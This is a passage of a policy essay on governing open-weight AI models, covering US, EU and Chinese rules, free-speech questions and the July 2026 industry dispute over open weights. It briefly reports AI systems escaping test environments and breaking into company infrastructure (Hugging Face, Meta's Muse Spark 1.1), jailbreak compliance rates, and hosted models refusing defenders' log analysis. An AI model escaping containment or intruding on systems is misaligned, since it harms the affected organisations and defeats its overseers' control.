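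The NTIA answers worries about irreversibility with its system of leading indicators, which works for known dangers that testers can look for in closed models. It doesn't answer MIRI's objection, because if testers miss an ability in the closed model, officials won't know that their time to respond has begun. In an endnote, the NTIA called loss of control an "as-yet speculative" risk and said that AI agents were at too early a stage to discuss in depth. That was a defensible description of the agents of mid-2024, which mostly weren't reliable enough for real-life use, but the NTIA left loss of control, one of the order's three examples of danger, almost unexamined.

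### After the order's revocation

In September 2024 the US AI Safety Institute was drafting guidance for developers on preventing misuse, including by monitoring hosted models. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) cites the NTIA's report in asking the institute to state explicitly that such advice shouldn't discourage open releases unless there is evidence of marginal risk.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This didn't formally cancel the monitoring programme, because section 4.6 had required only a consultation and a report, and the NTIA had already completed both. The section didn't oblige any agency to carry out the recommendations. It is unclear whether any agency had begun to keep the portfolio of risks, with its indicators and thresholds, in the six months since July.

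The revocation removed a likely source of evidence, because section 4.2 of the order had required companies developing dual-use foundation models to give the government the results of their safety tests. The government could still restrict weights through the powers the NTIA had mentioned, the Export Administration Act and new legislation, because neither depended on the order.

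## What governments have done about open weights since 2025

The NTIA's report left the US government able to restrict weights later but set no threshold for doing so. Since then the United States, the European Union and China have made or proposed rules that affect open-weight models. Some depend on how much computing power went into training, others on what a model can do, where it comes from, or whether its weights are public.

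| Measure | What it attaches to | Effect on publishing weights | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule, January 2025 | Training compute, for closed models only | None, because it exempted published weights | Never enforced; rescinded |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Openness | Encourages publication | Policy statement without legal duties |
| US licence order for two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Abilities of named hosted models | None | Withdrawn |
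| US bans on particular Chinese models | Country of origin and security risk | Could limit use in the US | Under discussion when reported in July |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act (US) | Openness and country of origin | Promotes American open models | Passed a House subcommittee in September |
| EU AI Act | Openness, and advanced capability presumed from compute | Lighter duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | Law |
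| Chinese export controls | Compute, size, ranking, training data and sensitive uses | Possibly a licence, often an automatic one | Draft, but exporters must already register |

### The United States: from an exemption to talk of bans

On 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office, the Commerce Department announced an export rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It mostly concerned advanced chips, but it also controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. It exempted published weights. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that the department was concerned about chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and human rights abuses.

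The department exempted open weights because it judged that the benefits of letting developers publish them "currently" outweighed the risks. Like the NTIA's "at this time", that wording left room for a change of mind. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, so every stronger open release would have raised the capability level at which the control began.

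*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption left the controls covering only a narrow class of models. A developer could have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for the whole world. This difference is defensible only while published models aren't very dangerous, on the ground that publication benefits researchers and small firms and a private transfer to a foreign buyer doesn't. The rule had no test for how dangerous a published model was.

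The rule never took practical effect. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, dates the rescission to May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule. The regulations were not formally rescinded until a new chip rule of 16 November 2026, which describes them as never enforced, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

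Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went beyond exempting open models and encouraged them, though it left developers to choose between open and closed release. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, quote the plan's reasoning that open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, and so have "geostrategic value". By that reasoning Chinese open models have it too, which worried Washington by the summer of 2026.

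In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order asking for early access to AI models for oversight, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Officials can use early access to learn what a model can do before anyone publishes it, but early access doesn't by itself stop publication.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even someone inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, attributes the order to the models' hacking abilities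 and notes that the department had removed the controls by early July.

Anthropic could comply only because it hosted both models. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July. Rogin and Frankel report that it came within three points of the best closed American model on a widely used index. The White House and Congress began considering proposals to ban or severely limit such models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a *New York Times* report that the White House preferred banning specific Chinese models to banning all of them.

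Officials had several complaints about these models, and a ban would address some better than others. They worried that hospitals, banks and governments might come to depend on software with Chinese political assumptions built in, and a ban on American use could reduce that dependence. They also worried that attackers could use the models, but a ban would do little to prevent this, because criminals can ignore it and people abroad could still download the weights. K3 was also not unusually dangerous for its time. The Decoder notes that it trailed leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity benchmarks.

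A third complaint was that Moonshot had distilled K3 from American models. US officials threatened investigations and sanctions, and Beijing first responded directly on 27 July, in the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). This complaint is about who owns the technology, so it would apply equally to a harmless model.

### Bills in Congress

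The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to find and address barriers to the adoption of American open models, according to the sponsor's office in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for risks such as data theft, censorship, weak safeguards and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would then publish its findings and compare the foreign models with American open ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance.

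The bill's security review therefore depends on a model's country of origin. If a Chinese and an American open model were equally dangerous, the government would examine whether the Chinese model could help with weapons and use the American one as a commercial comparison. The bill would not prohibit anyone from publishing weights. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026 and went to the full committee.

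The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, comes closer to a rule based on capability. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would set a company's obligations according to what its systems can do. Developers of the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. None of these duties would ban publishing weights, though a bad review would make publication harder to defend. In September, Jay Obernolte, one of the lawmakers behind the package, hoped for a hearing in November.

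A separate House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a response to a cyber incident involving OpenAI's models. This power would work much better on hosted models than on open ones, because no order can switch off the copies people already have.

### The European Union: an exemption that ends with systemic risk

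The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright compliance policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two requirements but must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

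A model qualifies only if its developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that restrict commercial use or require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. Meta's Muse Spark Open would probably not qualify, because larger companies need Meta's agreement before they sell access to it.

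The exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the act calls systemic risk. These are models with "high-impact capabilities", roughly those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American export rule. The EU treats compute only as a first indicator of capability, so a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that used less.

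The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may release the model openly, but doing so doesn't remove these duties.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, describes what a developer should do before release. Its safety chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The developer defines levels of risk in advance, tests the model, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must reduce it before putting the model on the market.

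The code has no separate threshold for open weights, but it requires safeguards to be robust enough against attack, including fine-tuning, for the way the developer plans to release the model. Meta's 2026 approach is similar. Signatories set their own limits, as Meta does, so two companies could follow the code faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same weights.

The code exempts developers from its security requirements for any model less capable than one that anyone can already download, similar to the American exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one. Guarding the weaker model would achieve little, but each strong open release also reduces the protection other developers must give their own weights.

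The act also gives the Commission the stronger power to require a developer, case by case, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission could use this power to stop a planned open release in Europe.

### China before the draft controls

Chinese developers publish the weights of more of their strongest models than American developers do, and their government encourages it. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading that line alone, because Xi also called for security and controllability and ended by urging better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

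Webster also infers that Chinese officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because the government can stop a Chinese company from releasing weights and allowed these releases. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, since the largest models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity and the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem to him a more plausible reason for officials to block releases.

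Shortly before Xi's speech, China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbing overseas access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). The most restrictive option discussed was barring public release. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected a tiered system in which developers could freely release basic models, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones within China. China's standards body had also begun drafting rules for how open models are released and reused, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

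### The October draft

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies could not export a prohibited technology and would need a licence to export a restricted one, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) by the American law firm Akin.

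The core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, would be restricted if the model met any one of these conditions:

- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain respects at the time of export.

ChinaTalk estimates that no released Chinese model had met the compute condition by 20 October. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is a fifth of the Chinese threshold but twice the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, met the size condition.

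The gap between compute and size comes from a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. A common rule of thumb for training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens

A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters might use 50 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word) and train on 60 trillion tokens. Its training would take about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (6 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume systemic risk, and China would require a licence because of the model's size, but its training would fall far short of 10^26 operations. If the model used all its parameters for every token, training would take 7.2 × 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk points out that a size threshold also has a weakness, because a developer can design a model with just under 2 trillion parameters.

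The ranking condition is the vaguest, because it refers to public evaluations of qualities such as overall performance, usage, safety and training efficiency without specifying who does the ranking. A model could qualify by being popular or efficient to train, neither of which is much evidence of danger. Rankings also change as competitors release models, so the same weights could stop needing a licence within months if enough better models appeared.

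Training data can also trigger controls. The draft prohibits exporting models that companies train on China's "core data" and offer as services, and restricts those trained on its "important data". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The article combines the conditions on training data and model size, but lawyers read them as separate. On that reading, a small model could need a licence because of its training data, even if no one can extract the data.

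### Whether publishing weights would need permission

The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic publication. This protects existing open-weight models but not unreleased ones. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final.

The ministry promises an easier route for new open releases. A spokesperson says in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that automatic licensing will let exports involving open-source AI development proceed once the company has registered them. Access through websites, apps and programming interfaces would not count as an export of the technology, but deploying a restricted model on foreign servers would. The US Commerce Department took the opposite view of hosted access in June, when it treated a foreigner's use of a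 hosted Anthropic model as an export.

A company might therefore only have to register a 3-trillion-parameter model before publishing it, but have to apply for a full licence to give the same weights privately to a foreign cloud provider. The American rule of 2025 was also stricter on private transfers than on publication. Unlike that rule, registration would tell Chinese officials about a release in advance and give them a chance to object informally.

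The controls were still a draft on 20 November, five days after the comment period closed, but the registration requirement has been in force since 16 October. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), explains that the requirement covers licensing weights for use abroad, and that companies can't yet rely on the promised exemptions. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered for both open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-media account cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). At least some open releases are therefore going ahead under the interim system.

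CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, reads the draft as a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open-weight models. Companies' behaviour somewhat supports this reading. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before releasing them, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights. But Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, and criminals' use of Chinese models gave all three companies another reason for caution. Automatic licensing is also evidence against a shift. Whether China is moving away from open weights depends mostly on how automatic the licences turn out to be.

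### No fixed capability limit

No rule in force in the United States, the EU or China sets a capability level above which developers may not publish weights. The EU requires developers to deal with dangerous capabilities but lets them define what is acceptable, though the Commission can intervene. The United States issued its June 2026 order in response to what two models could do, but did not publish a capability level that other developers could apply to their own models.

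China's draft comes closest, through its cyber provisions. According to Akin, the prohibited technologies include AI that generates malicious code and evades detection, if it meets specified thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Automatic licensing is available only for restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. If the ministry decided that an unpublished general model fell under this prohibition, its developer presumably could not publish the weights.

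The ministry probably would not apply the prohibition so widely. Jincheng Tongda & Neal thinks classification may depend on whether a system is specifically or mainly meant for a sensitive use. The prohibition would then cover a dedicated attack tool, but it might not cover a general model that is good at hacking, although that model could do the same damage.

Governments have practical reasons to prefer thresholds based on compute and model size. Developers can estimate both before training begins, and officials can check them without running dangerous tests. But neither measures what an attacker could do with the weights. The thresholds may all miss a small model trained for hacking, yet cover a large one that is mediocre at it. Fixed thresholds also become outdated as developers learn to build more capable models with the same computing power.

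### Are published weights protected speech?

The main legal objection in the United States is that publishing weights may be speech under the First Amendment. If it is, requiring a government licence to publish weights would be a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone speaks, which American courts are especially reluctant to allow.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption source code online. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), but the court withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case. The government then loosened the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

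The case for treating publication as expression is weaker for model weights than for source code. People write source code and other people can read it, whereas training sets a model's weights, and nobody can read an idea from billions of numbers. A digital recording is also a string of numbers that nobody reads, yet it conveys a performance to listeners, so being unreadable doesn't settle the question. Researchers also learn from weights and share modified versions with each other, but it is less clear what a developer expresses by publishing the file.

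Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections regardless. These might resemble the protections the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, go to court itself to keep a film from the public, and bear the burden of proof there. For weights, this would mean short deadlines, prompt review by a judge, and requiring the government to show that release is dangerous.

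The government can also respond on the merits, because it can sometimes regulate publication even when that publication is protected as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did and not what it expressed. A limit on publishing weights that help people build biological weapons could rest on the same distinction. The government would still have to show that the limit serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A threshold based on tested capability would meet that requirement more easily than one based on compute alone, which would also restrict harmless models.

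A ban on using particular Chinese models raises a different problem, because Americans have a right to receive speech from abroad. The Supreme Court recognised this right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down restrictions on mail containing foreign communist propaganda. But in January 2025 it upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market, largely because of the data the app collected. That reasoning fits a model hosted in China better than one an American company runs on its own machines, because the company need not send any data to the developer.

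## Mandatory testing or protection from restriction: Anthropic and the industry letter of July 2026

While Washington was considering bans on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, American companies argued in public about whether the government should restrict open models at all. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign. Three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that he didn't want a ban either, but that sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to go through safety tests before release.

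### What the signatories want

Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on open models without training their own or paying frontier-model prices for every task. They also expect open models to increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier.

The signatories admit that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think prohibition is the wrong remedy. They argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that outside researchers can examine an open model, find its flaws and build safeguards, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They also warn that relying on a few closed models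 creates "single points of failure".

The letter's signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying of closed models.

The signatories don't describe any model whose weights a developer should withhold. The word "premature" allows for later restrictions, much as the NTIA's "at this time" did, and the signatories accept protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They don't say whether a test before release could demonstrate a harm or whether someone must be hurt first. A signatory could support Amodei's proposal if a test is enough, but a restriction imposed only after someone is hurt would come too late for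 the model that caused the harm.

They also don't ask developers to publish everything, so a company can sign the letter and still offer its best models only as a hosted service, as several did. The first 25 signatories included developers of open models (Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral and Reflection), suppliers of hardware and cloud services (Nvidia, Dell, IBM and Microsoft) and software companies (Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow and Telnyx). The rest were three investors (Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital and Y Combinator), Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, the model-ranking site Arena, the mining company Mariana Minerals and the advocacy group American Innovators Network.

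PPC Land reports that 77 organisations had signed by the time Amodei replied. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. The later list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

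### Anthropic's reply

In the reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei writes that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to that danger because the worst model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

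He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones in both respects. But a ban on American businesses using Chinese models wouldn't help, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

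Amodei instead proposes three measures: keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Only the third directly concerns when a developer should withhold weights. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. He wants to use them to determine whether a particular open model poses an increased risk, rather than deciding this in advance for open models as a group.

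Anthropic (2026) had already published an Advanced AI Framework in June that would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators, and disclose results and incidents. According to The Decoder, qualified third parties would test four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers that broke the rules would face fines tied to their global revenue, with higher fines for repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

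In the July reply, Amodei doesn't define "sufficiently capable" or say what result would count as failing. He welcomes industry proposals to entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too. Without China's participation, an American test could stop an American developer from publishing weights while a Chinese developer published something similar.

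### Whether openness favours defenders

Amodei objects to the claims that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. This overstates the signatories' position. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that open models broaden defensive capability, which could be true even if attackers gained more. The two sides still disagree about what the government should assume before it has evidence. The signatories want it to hold off on restrictions, and Amodei wants it to test first.

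The two sides also have different attacks in mind. The signatories write about cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw and may be able to fix it quickly. Amodei writes about biology, where he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence takes years even in the best case, as the American vaccine programme did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Both could be right, and if so, a single rule for all dangerous capabilities would be a mistake.

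Both sides could cite an intrusion at Hugging Face that same month. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's infrastructure. Staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. No attack data or stolen credentials left its systems during the analysis.

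This is good evidence that a defender may need a model it controls, but weaker evidence about how capable that model has to be. GLM-5.2 was adequate for the job, so the episode doesn't show that developers should publish the weights of the most capable models. It also doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers from open models. Hugging Face wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Developers could reduce the problem by giving verified security teams hosted models with fewer restrictions, although the teams would still have to send their logs to another company.

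Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that the attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test environment. That supports the signatories' claim that closed models aren't inherently safe, though closed models still have the advantage that their developers can shut them down.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports another example from David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, who said Moonshot's Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. The figure comes from one developer who used the model and, even if accurate, concerns only how useful K3 is to defenders.

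### Whether a failed test would amount to a ban

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as saying that the release of frontier models "should be blocked or reversed" if they don't meet high safety standards. A government agency would have the power to block the release of an open-weight or a hosted model, but it could reverse the release only of a hosted one.

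The rule applies to both open and closed models, but it may affect them differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without safeguards can help with 40 of 100 steps in dangerous laboratory work, and the limit is ten. Filters keep the hosted version from helping with more than two, so it passes. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals and get help with all 40, so the open version fails. Regulators could treat the two versions identically by ignoring safeguards, but then the hosted version would also fail, and developers could sell neither.

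One answer is that the requirement is in effect a ban on publishing open models above some level of ability, if such models can never pass the test. That level also stays fixed while models improve, so a larger share of new models will exceed it each year. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* grants that, all else equal, the open version of a model is more susceptible to misuse than the closed version, and that its refusals are sometimes trivially easy to remove.

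The other answer is that, unlike a ban on open weights, this requirement wouldn't block harmless models, so most developers could go on publishing. Those with a dangerous model could try to make it pass by keeping hazardous knowledge out of the training data or by using what Amodei calls modular training strategies, which Anthropic has studied with the company AE Studio. If these methods improve, models that fail today could pass later. Even when a model fails, vetted researchers outside the company could get the weights under the tiered system that Özcan and colleagues propose.

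In practice, models without dangerous abilities could be released openly after testing, but the requirement would currently ban open release of models that have them, because their safeguards wouldn't survive hostile fine-tuning. Meta and OpenAI already treat some of their models as high-risk in biology before safeguards, and the group facing a ban may soon include most frontier models.

Exempting open models from testing would be hard to defend. Tech Policy Press cites Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted Meta model that reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of an outside tester's error and altered another company's internal systems. The article argues that it would make no sense for Meta to test version 1.2 less rigorously just because it planned to publish the weights.

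Amodei has since asked for more than the power to block a release. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that on 30 November he called for the US government to have the power to temporarily halt development of advanced systems. A halt during development would affect both open and closed models, because nobody outside the company has access to either at that stage.

### Google's case-by-case judgement

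Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and hosts its more capable Gemini models. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sets "critical capability levels" at which, without mitigations, a model could cause severe harm. The levels cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework mainly covers frontier models, but Google says it may also check whether weaker models have improved enough to need a full assessment, so a Gemma model could be assessed too.

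None of these levels requires Google to withhold weights. When a model reaches one, Google recommends a degree of security for the weights, but it may accept less if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks" and that the remaining risk of harm from deployment is acceptable. The wording of the exception covers even the highest level, a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. Google would presumably not use the exception there, because it recommends exceptional security for such a model and warns that unrestricted access to it could be catastrophic.

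Google uses two baselines. It compares a model's expected harm with the harm expected in a world without generative AI to decide whether the model has reached a misuse level. It considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model can therefore reach a critical level and still be acceptable to deploy if a rival's public model is equally capable and less protected. The first comparison resembles OpenAI's biology threshold, while the second is a marginal-risk test whose baseline shifts as other public models change.

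Google's reasons for its security levels are also relevant to the dispute between Amodei and the signatories. Google expects automated defences to limit the damage if the weights of a model with cyber capabilities are stolen, but warns that defences against some biological and similar threats are hard to build. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version of the framework an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

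### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Z.AI has published the most explicit position of the four developers here. The "red" class in its framework with Concordia AI is a threshold for withholding weights, but applying it takes a good deal of judgement.

It is unclear whether Mistral, DeepSeek or Moonshot has published its own threshold for withholding weights. Mistral, a French developer, opposed premature restrictions by signing the July letter and promised to define intolerable risks by signing the Seoul commitments. These positions are compatible, but an outsider can't tell from them which model Mistral would refuse to publish.

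DeepSeek and Moonshot didn't sign the Seoul commitments, and their conduct is the better guide to where they draw the line. DeepSeek's registration for open release shows that it intends to keep publishing its models. Moonshot has reportedly weakened the cyber abilities of its new models, which suggests that it considers some abilities too dangerous to publish, even if it would rather weaken a model than withhold it.

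In 2025, American government testers using common jailbreaks found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models, the Manhattan Institute reports. This matters for casual misuse, but it is less informative about where DeepSeek should draw a line for publishing weights, because that line can't depend on refusals.

### Commercial interests and a proposed trade

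Every party to the dispute has money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to hosted models, and free alternatives put pressure on their prices. According to Axios, Sacks and other critics say that rules for open models could amount to regulatory capture by making it harder for smaller competitors to release anything. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. Anthropic has been publicly traded since mid-November, so its shareholders now have an interest in the outcome too. On the other side, Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, cloud companies can rent out computers to run them, Hugging Face's business is built around hosting them, and investors fund start-ups that need cheap models. Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers gain users and influence when others build on their weights. Google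 and OpenAI mostly sell closed models, and signing the letter didn't oblige them to publish any weights. These interests don't show that either side is wrong, but they are a reason to check each side's evidence.

The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, would grant this protection to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American releases and would have less reason to build on Chinese models, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

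The institute says the models must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. It believes such models exist, but in a narrow range. Its figures include a UK AI Security Institute finding that the best Chinese open models trail the best closed models on cyber tasks by only four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. If the gap is similar for other abilities, an American laboratory that published its models a year after launch would be offering something weaker than what anyone could already download. To compete on capability, it would have to publish within about half a year.

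A model more capable than the Chinese alternatives also lets attackers do more, so the evaluators couldn't approve it just because an equally capable model was already available. They would have to find that the extra capability wasn't dangerous or was worth the risk. A laboratory could avoid part of this problem by matching the Chinese models' capability and competing on security instead. The institute cites tests in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on two American models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

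## The case that near-AGI weights should never be public

Under Amodei's proposal, a developer whose model failed a safety test could change the model and try again. A stricter position is that nobody should ever publish the weights of a model near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning one that comes close to matching skilled people across most intellectual work. Most of the best-known critics of open release attach a condition to their opposition, although people often attribute the stricter position to them. Some would rather nobody built such a model at all.

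### Who says "never" and who says "not yet"

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, comes closest to arguing that the weights should never be public. At a Toronto conference in February 2024, he urged regulators to close off large language models. *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports that he compared publishing them to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, the electronics chain. He gave no condition for opening them again. The comparison suggests that no condition would be enough, since better defences would not make it acceptable for shops to sell nuclear weapons. But that is an inference from an analogy, and Hinton was talking about big models in general, not near-AGI models specifically.

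AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* comes close to arguing that near-AGI weights should never be public. It warns that once AGI is widely released, whether deliberately or through a breach, its guardrails would be "as good as gone". The warning has no time limit, so it supports a permanent ban, although it is a claim about guardrails rather than a rule about publishing.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early and careful case for withholding weights temporarily in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to publish, "at least initially", but said this doesn't mean developers should never publish them. Publication could become safe as society grows more resilient and safety mechanisms improve. Until then, developers should consider other kinds of release by default if a model poses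 significant threats that its benefits don't outweigh. They also wanted testers to be able to fine-tune a model before its release, as OpenAI's researchers later did with gpt-oss. They did not claim that any 2023 model was too dangerous to publish.

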